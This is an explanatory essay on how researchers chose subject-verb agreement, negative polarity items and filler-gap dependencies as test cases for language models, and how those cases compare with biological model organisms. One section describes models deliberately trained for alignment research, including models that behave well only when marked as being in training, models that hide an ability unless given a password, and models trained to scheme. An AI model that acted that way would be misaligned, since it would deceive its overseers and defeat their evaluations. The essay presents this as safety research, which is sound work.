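# Choosing behaviours to study inside language models: lessons from subject-verb agreement, negative polarity items and filler-gap dependencies

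## What is a model organism, and how can a rule of grammar serve as one?

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word given the text before it, or to each word that could fill a masked position. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Developers do not program the rules of English into these models. Whatever a model learns about grammar comes from training on large amounts of text, and it is hard to tell from the outside what it has learned.

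From 2016 on, researchers concentrated on a few grammatical phenomena, hoping to learn how language models handle sentences in general. They mainly studied the agreement of a verb with its subject, the restricted use of words such as "any" and "ever", and the link between a question word and the distant position where a listener interprets it. Biologists have long studied flies and mice in the same way, and call them model organisms. AI researchers have borrowed the term, but many now use it for a language model that someone has deliberately trained to misbehave. Such models are used in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and in interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model. Researchers in both fields have to choose a few cases to study, although they want to understand many.

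### Flies and mice

In biology, a model organism is a non-human species that researchers study extensively in the hope that the results will apply to other species, especially more complex ones such as humans. This is roughly the definition in *Model Organisms* (2020), by the philosophers of science Ankeny and Leonelli. The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* and the mouse *Mus musculus* are standard examples. Geneticists took up both early in the twentieth century, before the label was common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), the term spread with the genome sequencing projects of the 1990s, and in 2000 the US National Institutes of Health published an official list of species.

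Convenience had a lot to do with which species ended up on it. Model organisms tend to breed easily and to live in large numbers in a laboratory. Breeders have also removed much of the natural variation from laboratory strains, so that an intervention has the same effect each time and other laboratories can repeat it. Once many people work on a species, others have a further reason to choose it, because the methods, databases and trained staff already exist. Dietrich and colleagues, whose work the encyclopedia summarises, drew up twenty criteria from scientists' own accounts of how they choose an organism. The criteria include "previous use", institutional support and even "affective and cultural attributes".

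A result from a fly may not hold for a human. Common descent gives some reason to expect that it will, since related species share genes and ways of developing, but Ankeny and Leonelli stress that each such extension needs its own evidence. Their example is programmed cell death, the regulated process by which an organism disposes of some of its own cells. Researchers identified key genes for it in the nematode worm *C. elegans*. Others then found corresponding genes in humans, and found the basic features of the process in plants as well as animals. The worm was a convenient place to start, but the later comparisons were needed to show that the finding was general.

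Biologists sometimes choose an animal only because it is convenient to study. The physiologist August Krogh observed in 1929 that for many problems there is some animal on which they can be studied most conveniently. The squid is a classic case because its nerve fibre is so large that researchers could control the voltage across it far more easily than in other animals. Philosophers call such species Krogh organisms, which suit one question very well, but biologists do not usually generalise from them as they do from flies and mice.

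### What a model organism stands for

Ankeny and Leonelli distinguish two ways in which a result can apply beyond the animal studied. *Representational scope* is how widely the result extends to other organisms. *Representational target* is the phenomena that researchers use the organism to study. Red-eared terrapins are a model for how turtles grow shells. A finding about them might hold for every turtle but explain nothing about digestion. On Ankeny and Leonelli's account, an ordinary experimental animal may be narrow in either respect, whereas researchers treat a model organism as wide in both.

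The biologist Jessica Bolker had made a different distinction in 2009. An *exemplar* represents a larger class to which it belongs, as the zebrafish does for the embryonic development of vertebrates. A *surrogate* substitutes for one particular thing that researchers cannot study directly, for practical or ethical reasons, as a mouse substitutes for a patient. The concern with an exemplar is whether one member can represent the whole class, whereas a surrogate needs only to respond to the treatment under study as its target would, and may differ from it in other ways. Ankeny and Leonelli point out that Bolker's terms do not match theirs, because a surrogate has both a specific target and a limited scope, and the classic model organisms often serve as both surrogates and exemplars.

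Some philosophers do not accept that model organisms represent anything. Levy and Currie, whose view the encyclopedia also sets out, regard them as specimens from which biologists extrapolate, using background knowledge such as common ancestry. Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda (2026), in *Modeling versatility as the hallmark of model organisms*, emphasise versatility. In earlier work they had argued that the fly itself is a carrier rather than a model, and that researchers pick out some mechanism in it and model that. This distinction matters for language models, where it is easy to confuse the network people experiment on with the behaviour they are trying to explain.

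### A behaviour that many people study

AI researchers were comparing their test cases to fruit flies long before language models. In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod defended his use of expensive computer time by calling chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence. Chess was attractive because, as Claude Shannon had noted in 1950, its moves and goal are sharply defined and it is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. The historian Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, argues that the choice distorted the field. Searching through enormous trees of possible moves won games, so researchers worked on that rather than on methods that might have generalised. Computers became very good at chess, but in Ensmenger's judgement the work produced little fundamental theory.

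Linguists use the metaphor as well. Ullman, Bulut and Walenski (2024), in *Hijacking limitations of working memory load to test for composition in language*, call the contrast between regular and irregular forms, such as "walked" and "dug", a well-studied model organism in language. They want to know which words people store whole and which they assemble from parts, and English past tenses are a convenient test case.

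Subject-verb agreement has played the same role for language models. *Under the Hood* (2018), a study of how networks keep track of agreement, says that researchers use it "as a proxy for understanding syntactic structure". Such a behaviour is a *test phenomenon*, one that many researchers study because it is convenient and because they think it represents a wider class. Ankeny and Leonelli's terms apply fairly well. The target is the ability the behaviour is supposed to reveal, here tracking the structure of a sentence. The scope is the range of other constructions, languages and models to which the findings extend. In Bolker's terms the phenomenon is an exemplar. The biological comparison is a little loose, since a rule of grammar is more like a trait than a species. The counterpart of the fly is a widely used network, such as GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, or one of the openly available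 Pythia models. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) still uses agreement in Pythia models as its test case, a decade after the first such experiments.

Researchers can also study behaviours that don't come from grammar books. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence in which John and Mary go to the store and John gives a drink to someone. The likely next word is "Mary", and the task is called indirect object identification. Nobody had trained the model specifically to do this, and Wang and colleagues call it a natural behaviour. Other researchers then took up the task, partly for practical reasons. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) lists some, most of which would be familiar to a fly geneticist: the right answer is a single word-unit and so easy to score, the experimenter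 can vary the names and places at will, the model gets some prompts wrong, and there are already published results to compare against.

Whether an artificial network can be a model organism is debated. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry notes that networks share no evolutionary history with animals, which leaves it unclear what class of things they represent, and it cites an argument by Hardalupas that they are closer to Krogh organisms. That debate, though, concerns networks as stand-ins for human and animal minds. Using one language model as a stand-in for another is an easier case, because most current language models share a basic architecture, a training task and a good deal of training text. These common origins give some reason to extrapolate from one model to another, much as common descent does in biology, but they do not establish how far the findings extend. Two models of the same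 design can differ just because their training began from different random numbers, which is why *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* repeats its analysis across model sizes and random seeds.

### A model trained to have a trait

The other use of the term dates from August 2023, when Hubinger, Schiefer and colleagues published *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a proposal for a new line of alignment research at the AI company Anthropic. They complained that the most worrying failures were almost entirely hypothetical. People had argued at length about AI systems that behave well in training so they can pursue some other goal later, but there was hardly any strong evidence on whether this could happen or what would cause or prevent it. They proposed to create such failures on purpose, in small pieces. One experiment might produce a model with a goal that conflicts with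 what people want, and another might produce a model that can tell whether it is in training. Researchers would eventually combine the pieces into a full demonstration.

In one of their sample designs, the experimenters use the prompt to instruct a model to tell users that the AI hates them. They then train the model to be helpful and harmless in the usual way, by rewarding answers that get high scores from a second model built to imitate human preferences. A tag marks every input as training or deployment, and the model can reason in a private space hidden from the scoring model. After training, the experimenters switch the tag to deployment. If the hostile message now appears, the model has kept up good behaviour only while the tag indicated training. Later versions would remove some of this help. They might, for example, drop the instruction and the tag, so that the model would have to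 infer its situation from hints in the text.

Hubinger and colleagues describe four degrees of realism, which depend on how much of this help the failure needs:

- The model can produce the behaviour when experimenters explicitly train or prompt it to.
- The behaviour arises by itself, but in a training set-up that favours it.
- It arises under normal training.
- It arises even though the developers designed the training to discourage it.

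A model at the bottom of the scale shows only that the behaviour is possible, whereas one at the top gives some evidence of how likely the behaviour is when developers are trying to avoid it. The proposal also set out two uses for these models, with conflicting requirements. Researchers would use them to learn what causes misalignment, for which realism matters a great deal, and to test whether safety techniques, including interpretability, can catch a model already known to be deceptive.

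*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) defines model organisms as language models trained to show undesired or unnatural behaviours, and notes that researchers frequently use them to evaluate interpretability methods. These are *trained model organisms*, as distinct from test phenomena, which researchers find in models that nobody has altered to produce them.

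By 2026 the label covered enough different things that people began to sort them. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, endorses Francis Rhys Ward's taxonomy of three types. *Worst-case* organisms make a safety problem as hard as possible, so that a technique that succeeds on them should also succeed on real models. One example is a model that hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password. To create *natural* organisms, researchers make a plausible change to a realistic training process and watch what happens. *Constructed* organisms are trained directly to have the feared property, by whatever means work. For example, researchers train a model to scheme in order to see how a scheming model behaves.

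Worst-case and constructed organisms are similar, because in both cases the experimenter trains for the property itself. They differ in the inference the experimenter wants to draw. A worst-case organism has to be at least as difficult as the real thing, whether or not it resembles it, while a constructed organism only has to resemble it. Critics also doubted that anyone can be sure a worst-case organism is harder than the real case. The doubt seems fair to me in principle, since a secret may be hard to extract by questioning a model and still be easy to find by examining its internals.

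In 2026, some alignment researchers raised a further objection, to the use of the name "model organism" for deliberately trained models. Biologists study flies and laboratory mice, which descend from wild animals, on the assumption that they are fairly typical of other animals. A mouse strain that reliably develops cancer is instead a *disease model*, and its tumours can differ from human ones because they often stem from a single altered gene and appear in young, otherwise healthy animals. The researchers argued that deliberately trained models are more like the cancer-prone mice. They would keep "model organism" for models that come out of ordinary training and call the others pathology models or trait models. The people who build these models had already made much the same comparison. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger likened the work to mouse studies that build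 examples of a disease in the laboratory, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares the models to mice with induced diseases.

The dispute is substantive because a disease model is a surrogate. It has to respond to tests and treatments as the real condition would, and similar symptoms do not guarantee that. *How to train your model organism* (2026) sets criteria based on this concern. The trained model should reliably show the intended behaviour, keep the general abilities of the original model, and produce text and internal activity without obvious, unrealistic traces of the extra training. Szablewski and colleagues doubt that current trained model organisms are valid stand-ins for this purpose.

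### From probabilities to grammar

Experiments on test phenomena start from the probabilities that a language model assigns. Researchers often convert these to *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of a word's probability in its context:

surprisal(wₜ) = −log₂ P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here wₜ is the word at position t, and the words before it are the context. Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, a word with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and a certain word has 0 bits. Differences in surprisal correspond to ratios of probability, so if one verb is four times as probable as another in the same place, its surprisal is 2 bits lower.

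Most experiments test a language model's grammar with *minimal pairs*. Each pair has two sentences that differ only in the property under test, one acceptable and the other not. In *targeted syntactic evaluation*, researchers compare the model's probabilities within such pairs, using sentences built to isolate one rule. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports that asking a chatbot directly whether a sentence is grammatical has given mixed results.

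| Phenomenon | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject-verb agreement | The farmer near the clerks knows many people. | The farmer near the clerks know many people. |
| Negative polarity item | No guest has ever complained. | The guest has ever complained. |
| Filler-gap dependency | I know what the guest brought to the party. | I know that the guest brought to the party. |

The agreement pair comes from *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020). An English verb in the present tense agrees in number with the main noun of its subject, here "farmer". The nearer noun, "clerks", is an *attractor*, a noun between subject and verb whose number differs from the subject's. A system that matched the verb to the closest noun would favour "know" and get the sentence wrong. The test also includes a version with the numbers swapped, "The farmers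 near the clerk know many people", and a model passes an item only if it gives the correct verb the higher probability in both versions. A model that always favoured "know" would therefore get half of the comparisons right but pass no items.

A *negative polarity item* is a word such as "any" or "ever" that is acceptable only in certain contexts, for instance under negation. The expression that makes it acceptable is called its *licensor* ("no" in the table). A *filler-gap dependency* links a displaced phrase, the *filler*, to the empty position where it is understood, the *gap*. In "what the guest brought to the party", the filler "what" stands for the thing brought, and the gap follows "brought". If "that" replaces "what", nothing fills the gap and the sentence is ungrammatical. Some parts of a sentence, called *islands*, cannot contain a gap linked to a filler outside them. Relative clauses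 are islands, so English speakers reject "I know what the guest who brought arrived late".

For agreement, the experimenter compares two verbs in the same context. For the other pairs in the table, it is natural to compare one word in two contexts. The experimenter can measure the surprisal of "ever" after "No guest has" and after "The guest has", or of "to" after "brought" with and without an earlier "what". A model that has learned the pattern should show lower surprisal in the acceptable sentence.

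### Behaviour, probes and interventions

All of these tests measure what a model predicts, but they don't show how it arrives at the prediction. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports that models' accuracy is uneven across kinds of difficult sentence, and raises the possibility that they rely on specific patterns or surface cues and have no general agreement rule. To find out more, researchers look at a model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes at each word in each layer.

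A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off those numbers. They might record the activations after "The farmer near the clerks" and thousands of similar phrases, label each one by whether its subject is singular or plural, and train the probe to predict the label. If it succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about the subject's number. The model may not use that information to choose a verb, however, because a probe can detect information that has no influence on the output.

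Interventions address this by changing the activations. In *activation patching*, the experimenter runs the model on "The farmers near the clerk" and saves one internal activation, then runs it on "The farmer near the clerk" and replaces the activation at the same place with the saved one. Suppose d is the log-probability of "know" minus that of "knows". The effect of the patch is then

(d after patching − d for the singular sentence) / (d for the plural sentence − d for the singular sentence)

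A value of 0 means the replacement changed nothing, and a value of 1 means it moved the prediction all the way to the plural sentence's. If d is −2 for the singular sentence, +2 for the plural one and +1 after patching, the effect is 3/4. An effect that large is evidence that the replaced activation carries information about grammatical number that the model uses, at least in these sentences.

Using similar causal interventions, Wang and colleagues explained the John-and-Mary behaviour in terms of 26 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, which they grouped into 7 classes. Researchers call a set of components that work together like this a *circuit*. A circuit found on one sentence template may not operate on another. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* therefore looks for agreement circuits in sentences where a prepositional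 phrase separates the subject and verb, then tests them on sentences where a relative clause separates the two and on sentences where nothing does.

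## Why did these three phenomena become the standard tests?

In 2016 many language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary of what they have read. Nothing in their design represents phrases or clauses. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, asked whether one common type, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), could still learn from ordinary text that sentences have structure. They chose subject-verb agreement as their test case. They pointed out that negative polarity items and reflexive pronouns such as "herself" also depend on sentence structure, but agreement had several practical advantages.

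### Agreement

Linguists already used agreement to argue that people group words into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys" because "keys" is the head of the phrase "the keys to the cabinet". Any number of words can separate the two, so a system that looks back over a fixed number of words will sometimes miss the subject. Linzen and colleagues reasoned that a network's success at agreement would be "highly suggestive" of an ability to master hierarchical structure. The inference is a little weaker for a network than for a person, since linguists have plenty of other evidence that people use phrases.

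A simple alternative to the grammatical rule is to make the verb agree with the most recent noun. This gives the right answer in most sentences, but the wrong one whenever the last noun before the verb is an attractor. Other strategies also have predictable error rates. Random guessing is wrong half the time, and always choosing the singular, the more common form, was wrong for 32% of the verbs in the 2016 data. Researchers could compare a network's errors with these rates to rule out some of the strategies it might be using.

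Test sentences for subject-verb agreement took little work to produce. Linzen and colleagues searched Wikipedia for present-tense verbs, hid each verb and recorded whether it was singular or plural, which gave them about 1.35 million examples. Nobody had to mark the subjects by hand, and the network only had to choose between singular and plural. The researchers kept 90% of the examples for testing because they needed enough of the less common constructions. Hard cases are rare in ordinary writing, so even a network that saw only the common nouns before the verb chose correctly about 96% of the time. To find the hard cases, the researchers ran an automatic parser over the test sentences and sorted them by the number of attractors.

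Psychologists, meanwhile, had been studying human agreement errors for twenty-five years. In *Broken Agreement*, Bock and Miller (1991) ran three experiments in which speakers completed sentence beginnings designed to produce mistakes like "The cost of the improvements have not yet been estimated". They varied the number and animacy of the nouns to test whether a noun that resembles a typical subject is more likely to mislead people. Wagers, Lau and Phillips later extended this work from speaking to reading in *Agreement attraction in comprehension*. Researchers could use such data to check whether the sentences that mislead networks also mislead people. A perfect score also seems an odd standard, since fluent speakers who know the rule still break it.

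### Negative polarity items and filler-gap dependencies

Agreement tests little beyond grammatical number, which English marks on the words themselves. Negative polarity items also involve meaning. Negation licenses them, but so do "if" ("If you ate any cookies, tell me") and "only". These words look nothing alike, so linguists explain what they have in common by their meaning.

A licensor must also have the right *scope*, the part of the sentence it applies to. In both "No guest with luggage has ever complained" and "The guest with no luggage has ever complained", "no" comes before "ever", but it applies to the complaining only in the first. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* explains that scope depends on how the words group into phrases. Here again there is a simple rival rule, "accept 'ever' after any negative word", and the experimenter can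 write sentences on which it fails.

Filler-gap dependencies can stretch across several clauses, as in "I know what the host said the cook thought the guest brought", whereas a verb and its subject belong to the same clause, however many words separate them. The model also has to predict that something will be missing, which in this example is the object of "brought".

Islands are the hard cases because a system that merely expected a gap somewhere after "what" would wrongly accept one inside an island. The linguist John Ross described these restrictions on gaps in 1967, and they have featured prominently in arguments about whether grammar is innate. Those arguments arise because children hear many acceptable questions, but hardly anyone tells them which questions are impossible.

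Negative polarity items and filler-gap dependencies are harder to test than agreement. An experimenter can make a minimal pair for agreement by taking a sentence from Wikipedia and changing the number of the verb. That method does not work for other phenomena, as Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) point out in *BLiMP*, so someone has to write the sentences. Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, say that phenomena beyond agreement often require "more experimental ingenuity".

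### An old argument and a new workshop

The 2016 experiments also continued an older dispute. Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition held that children could not learn grammar from what they hear without some inborn knowledge of it. Critics of neural networks doubted that a system without explicit symbols could represent sentence structure properly. Elman (1991) responded in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* by training a small recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from an invented language. The language had four nouns and six verbs, each in singular and plural forms, plus two names and the word "who".

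One of the test sentences was "boys who Mary chases feed cats". After "chases", the network has to predict a plural verb, so it must retain the number of "boys" past the singular "Mary". It must also not predict an object after "chases", although the verb normally requires one, because "boys" already fills that role. Elman's toy language contained agreement with an attractor and a simple filler-gap dependency, twenty-five years before the Wikipedia experiments. Elman conceded that the work had "barely scratched the surface" of the phenomena in real languages and did not deal with meaning. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) mentions several such studies from before the revival of neural networks in the 2010s. By 2016, researchers could train networks on millions of real sentences and ask Elman's question again.

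Much of the later work depended on shared materials and personal contact. Linzen and colleagues put their code and data online. When Google released BERT, a model that predicts masked words from the text on both sides, Yoav Goldberg, one of the 2016 authors, could test it quickly because three sets of test sentences already existed. *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (2019) reused the Wikipedia sentences, a hand-designed set, and a set of *nonce sentences*, which are grammatical but meaningless because the experimenters replaced the content words at random. *Does BERT agree?* (2019) then extended the tests to more languages and to other kinds of agreement, such as agreement between French adjectives and nouns.

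In October 2018 Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, who was lead author of the 2016 study, organised the first BlackboxNLP workshop, on what neural networks learn about language. They received 75 submissions, and more than 600 people signed up. All three phenomena were on the programme. *Under the Hood*, which examined how networks keep track of agreement, won the best-paper award. Other papers tested agreement in Basque and Italian, and some covered negative polarity items and filler-gap dependencies. In their report on the workshop, Alishahi and colleagues already called the agreement datasets "popular" and said that the field needed more standardisation.

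In the preface to his thesis, *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), Jumelet recalls that Dieuwke Hupkes discussed the Linzen paper on agreement in one of his master's courses. He asked to work with her, and they published a study of negative polarity items at the BlackboxNLP workshop. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how an interest in agreement could lead directly to work on negative polarity items.

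For a while the three were about equally popular. In their survey of earlier work that compared acceptable and unacceptable sentences, Warstadt and colleagues list six studies of agreement, five of negative polarity items and six of filler-gap dependencies or islands, against three of argument structure. Later, in *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 studies of transformers, the design behind most current language models, and found that agreement was well studied, with much less work on negative polarity items and very little on filler-gap dependencies. The review probably understates how much attention the last two received, because it left out recurrent networks, which were the subject of much of the early work on both. Even so, only agreement became a standard test in the way the fruit fly became a standard laboratory animal.

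### How BLiMP and SyntaxGym work

By 2019 there were many studies, but each used its own measures and covered only a few constructions, so their results were hard to combine. Warstadt and colleagues built BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, to solve this problem. It has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, called paradigms, grouped into 12 broader phenomena. Of the 67 paradigms, 28 cover subject-verb agreement (6), negative polarity items (7), filler-gap dependencies (7) and islands (8).

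To build a paradigm, linguists write a template that specifies the order of phrases in the acceptable and the unacceptable sentence. A program then fills the template from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. Each item is labelled for grammar and meaning, so the program can choose, for instance, a subject that suits the verb. Some of the sentences are still strange, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because both sentences in a pair are equally strange.

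Twenty people checked BLiMP's labels by judging five pairs from each paradigm, 6,700 judgments in all. BLiMP kept a paradigm only if the majority agreed with the intended answer on at least four of the five pairs, which eliminated two paradigms. Over the whole benchmark, the majority agreed with the labels 96.4% of the time, and individuals agreed 88.6% of the time.

The scoring is simple. A language model assigns a probability to a whole sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

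P(sentence) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The model gets a pair right if the acceptable sentence has the higher probability. Its score is the percentage of pairs it gets right, so guessing gives 50%. Longer sentences and rarer words lower the probability whether or not the grammar is correct, so the designers required the two sentences to have the same length and to differ in at most one vocabulary item. (They count "drop by" as one item, like "visit".)

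SyntaxGym, a platform that Gauthier and colleagues released in 2020, uses a stricter format from experimental psychology. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, by several of the same authors, describes the method. A test suite typically has 20 to 30 items, each in several versions, often four. The experimenters measure surprisal at one critical place in the sentence, rather than over the whole sentence, and state in advance which versions should have higher surprisal there.

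One suite uses sentences that tempt the reader into a wrong analysis. These four follow its pattern:

- A: The guest called during dinner complained …
- B: The guest chosen during dinner complained …
- C: The guest who was called during dinner complained …
- D: The guest who was chosen during dinner complained …

In A, a reader tends to take "called" as the main verb, with the guest doing the calling, and then "complained" comes as a surprise. The form "chosen" rules that reading out, and so do the words "who was". If S is the surprisal of "complained" in each version, a model passes the item only when all three of these hold:

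S(A) > S(B)

S(A) > S(C)

S(A) − S(B) > S(C) − S(D)

Suppose the four values are 12, 8, 7 and 6 bits. The model passes, because changing the verb lowers the value by 4 bits without "who was" and by only 1 bit with it. If the fourth value were 3 bits, changing the verb would lower the value by 4 bits in both cases. The model would then fail the item, because it might just assign "complained" a higher probability after "chosen", whatever the structure of the sentence. Because a model must meet several conditions at once, random guessing scores only about 25% over all the suites.

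The designers of both benchmarks relied heavily on earlier work. Of the 34 suites in *A Systematic Assessment*, 33 are adapted from published tests, including 3 on agreement, 4 on negative polarity items and 6 on filler-gap dependencies. The early choices of phenomena thus became part of the standard tests. However, the benchmarks' influence was limited. Graichen and colleagues found that only 42 of the 337 studies they examined used any benchmark, with 29 using BLiMP and 3 using SyntaxGym.

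### What the tests left out

Argument structure (which verbs can take which kinds of object) is the clearest omission from the three standard phenomena. For example, "Rose wasn't disturbing Mark" is acceptable but "Rose wasn't boasting Mark" is not. BLiMP covers it with 9 paradigms, more than for any other phenomenon. Argument structure was probably less attractive as a first test because much of it depends on the individual verb. A model could succeed by memorising that "boast" takes no object, so its success would reveal little about how it handles sentence structure.

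"She threw him the keys" and "She sliced him some bread" share a pattern that seems to carry a meaning apart from the verb's, roughly that someone receives something. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, adapted experiments in which people sort sentences to see whether they group them by verb or by pattern. Each sentence combines one of four verbs with one of four such patterns. Li concluded that language models have knowledge of these patterns.

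Some omissions follow from the format of the tests. BLiMP's pairs are single sentences, so they cannot show whether a model follows a topic, or a pronoun's reference, from one sentence to the next. The benchmark covers only one of Chomsky's three principles for pronouns, because the other two concern which person a pronoun may refer to, and a plain string of words doesn't record that. It also covers only a few special cases of ellipsis, since leaving words out usually makes the two sentences in a pair different lengths. *A Systematic Assessment* finds that its own test suites cover 16 of the 47 phenomena in an introductory syntax textbook.

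The largest omission is other languages. Warstadt and colleagues chose English because it was the native language of the linguists who wrote the templates. Of the studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed, 69% tested only English and 91% included it. A list of phenomena from English leaves out Chinese classifiers, the words that stand between a number and a noun. English also has unusually little agreement, whereas Basque verbs can agree with their objects as well as their subjects. Among later benchmarks, the Spanish version of SyntaxGym tests the subjunctive and flexible word order, and MultiBLiMP covers about a hundred languages but only tests agreement.

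### Was agreement another chess?

Ensmenger argues that AI researchers adopted chess only partly for its clear rules, which checkers and Go also have. Chess players already had a notation that programmers could turn into data, a rating system that measured progress in numbers, and regular tournaments. Programmers also had a simple method, minimax, which searches ahead assuming that each side will make its best move, and which played better with every faster computer. After a minimax program won the Association for Computing Machinery's first computer chess championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost entirely gave up on the alternatives. In 1997 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, compared the result to a genetics that had concentrated on breeding fruit flies for racing, which would have produced some science but mainly "very fast fruit flies".

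Agreement came with similar ready-made resources, and the minimal pair did influence what people tested, since a rule was less likely to get into a benchmark if it could not be reduced to a small change in a short sentence. But the history is different in two respects.

Li notes that tests like these are for understanding models already in wide use, and that building new models to score well on them matters less. The tests did not become a competition that drove model design. Developers replaced recurrent networks with transformers because transformers did better on most language tasks, and results on subject-verb agreement had little influence on that choice.

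Second, researchers used many methods, whereas chess programmers kept to minimax for decades. Graichen and colleagues found a fairly even mix of behavioural tests, probes and studies of internal mechanisms, with more than 80 specific techniques among the 140 studies of mechanisms. Researchers were also willing to drop a popular method. After an influential critique of probing in 2022, the number of probing studies of models like BERT fell from 27 that year to 11 the next.

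Researchers narrowed what they studied. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results in the review, and BERT with its variants for 58%. Only 19% of the studies intervened on a model to test what causes its behaviour. This looks more like the history of the actual fruit fly than that of chess. Ensmenger recounts that geneticists who adopted the fly learned a great deal about how traits pass from parents to offspring, while embryology was neglected. But starting with agreement may not have contributed much to the gaps in the linguistic work. Graichen and colleagues attribute them partly to the early availability of BERT and to the tools at hand, which made some phenomena easier to study than others, especially in English. A different first test case might have left many of the same gaps.

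## What did the agreement tests show, and why was the first verdict reversed?

The first large study of agreement, in 2016, concluded that networks could learn the rule if researchers trained them on it directly, but that training them to predict the next word was not enough. By 2018, two other groups had shown that ordinary language models could also learn the rule.

### The verdict of 2016

Linzen and colleagues trained small LSTMs on 9% of their 1.35 million Wikipedia examples. Each LSTM had 50 units, the numbers in which it keeps its running summary of the text. The researchers compared four kinds of training:

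| Training | What the network does | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number prediction | Reads the words before the verb and classifies the verb as singular or plural | 0.83% |
| Verb inflection | Does the same, but also receives the singular form of the verb | 0.80% |
| Grammaticality judgment | Reads a whole sentence and classifies it as grammatical or ungrammatical | 2.5% |
| Language modelling | Predicts each next word | 6.78% |

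The first three kinds of training give the network direct information about grammar. In the grammaticality task, for example, the researchers changed the number of the verb in half of the sentences and labelled those sentences ungrammatical. The language model received no such labels. The researchers tested it by comparing the probabilities it gave to the two forms of the verb, such as "write" and "writes".

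The error rate of 0.83% is weak evidence that the network mastered the rule, because most of the test sentences were easy. A network that saw only the common nouns before the verb was wrong just 4.2% of the time, and one that also saw pronouns and names was wrong 4.5% of the time.

A system can have a high average score and still fail every hard sentence. Suppose that 50 of a test's 1,000 sentences are hard because they contain an attractor. A rule that matches the verb to the nearest noun gets all 50 wrong and the other 950 right, so it scores 95%. A system that gets 92% of the easy sentences right (874) and 80% of the hard ones (40) scores only 91.4%, even though it is far better on the sentences that require grammatical structure.

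These proportions are realistic. In *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018) counted the attractors in the 2016 test set and found none in 94.7% of the sentences, one in 4.3%, and two or more in about 1%. They included only sentences in which all the nouns between subject and verb had the same number, so the nearest-noun rule fails whenever one of these sentences has an attractor.

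Linzen and colleagues therefore looked at the hard sentences separately. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the number-prediction network had an error rate of 6.5% with singular subjects and 5.4% with plural ones. Networks given only the nouns had error rates of 40% to 46% on such sentences. With four attractors, the number-prediction network's error rate was still only 17.6%, compared with up to 84% for a noun-only network. Distance alone hardly raised the error rate, even when up to 15 words, none of them nouns, separated the subject from the verb.

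The number-prediction network had evidently learned to use the words around the nouns, and it depended heavily on small grammatical words such as "that". In sentences with a single attractor, its error rate was 3.2% when there was no relative clause, 9.9% when "that" or a similar word introduced one, and 25% when the relative clause had no such word, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are also run-of-the-mill".

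The language model did much worse, with an overall error rate even higher than that of the noun-only networks. It chose the wrong verb form about a third of the time when there was a single attractor. In the hardest sentences it did worse than chance, so the attractors must have been pulling its predictions towards the wrong form.

The language model may have been too small for its task, since it had to choose among 10,000 words with the same 50 units that the other networks used to choose between two answers. Linzen and colleagues therefore tested a Google language model that had about 300 times as many units and had learned from a billion words of text. They gave it 500 sentences for each number of attractors. With one attractor, it got 28.5% wrong, compared with 32.6% for their own small model on the same sentences. With four, it did worse than always choosing the singular.

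They concluded that language modelling alone was "not sufficient" for learning such dependencies, and that developers who need a network to follow grammar should add more direct training. They also thought this made LSTMs less plausible as models of how children learn, since children rarely hear ungrammatical sentences labelled as such.

### Nonsense sentences in four languages

Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, including Linzen, reached a different conclusion in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018). They began with a weakness that could have made the 2016 networks look better than they were. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a network might choose "bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't, without identifying the subject.

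To remove such clues they used nonce sentences, an idea that goes back to Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". The procedure had four steps:

1. Search collections of grammatically annotated sentences for pairs of words that must agree in number and have at least three words between them.
2. Replace every noun, verb, adjective and other content word with a random one of the same type and grammatical form. Leave words such as "the" and "for" alone.
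3. Repeat this to make nine nonce versions of each original.
4. Give the language model the sentence up to the second word of the pair, and check whether the correct form of that word is more probable than the incorrect one.

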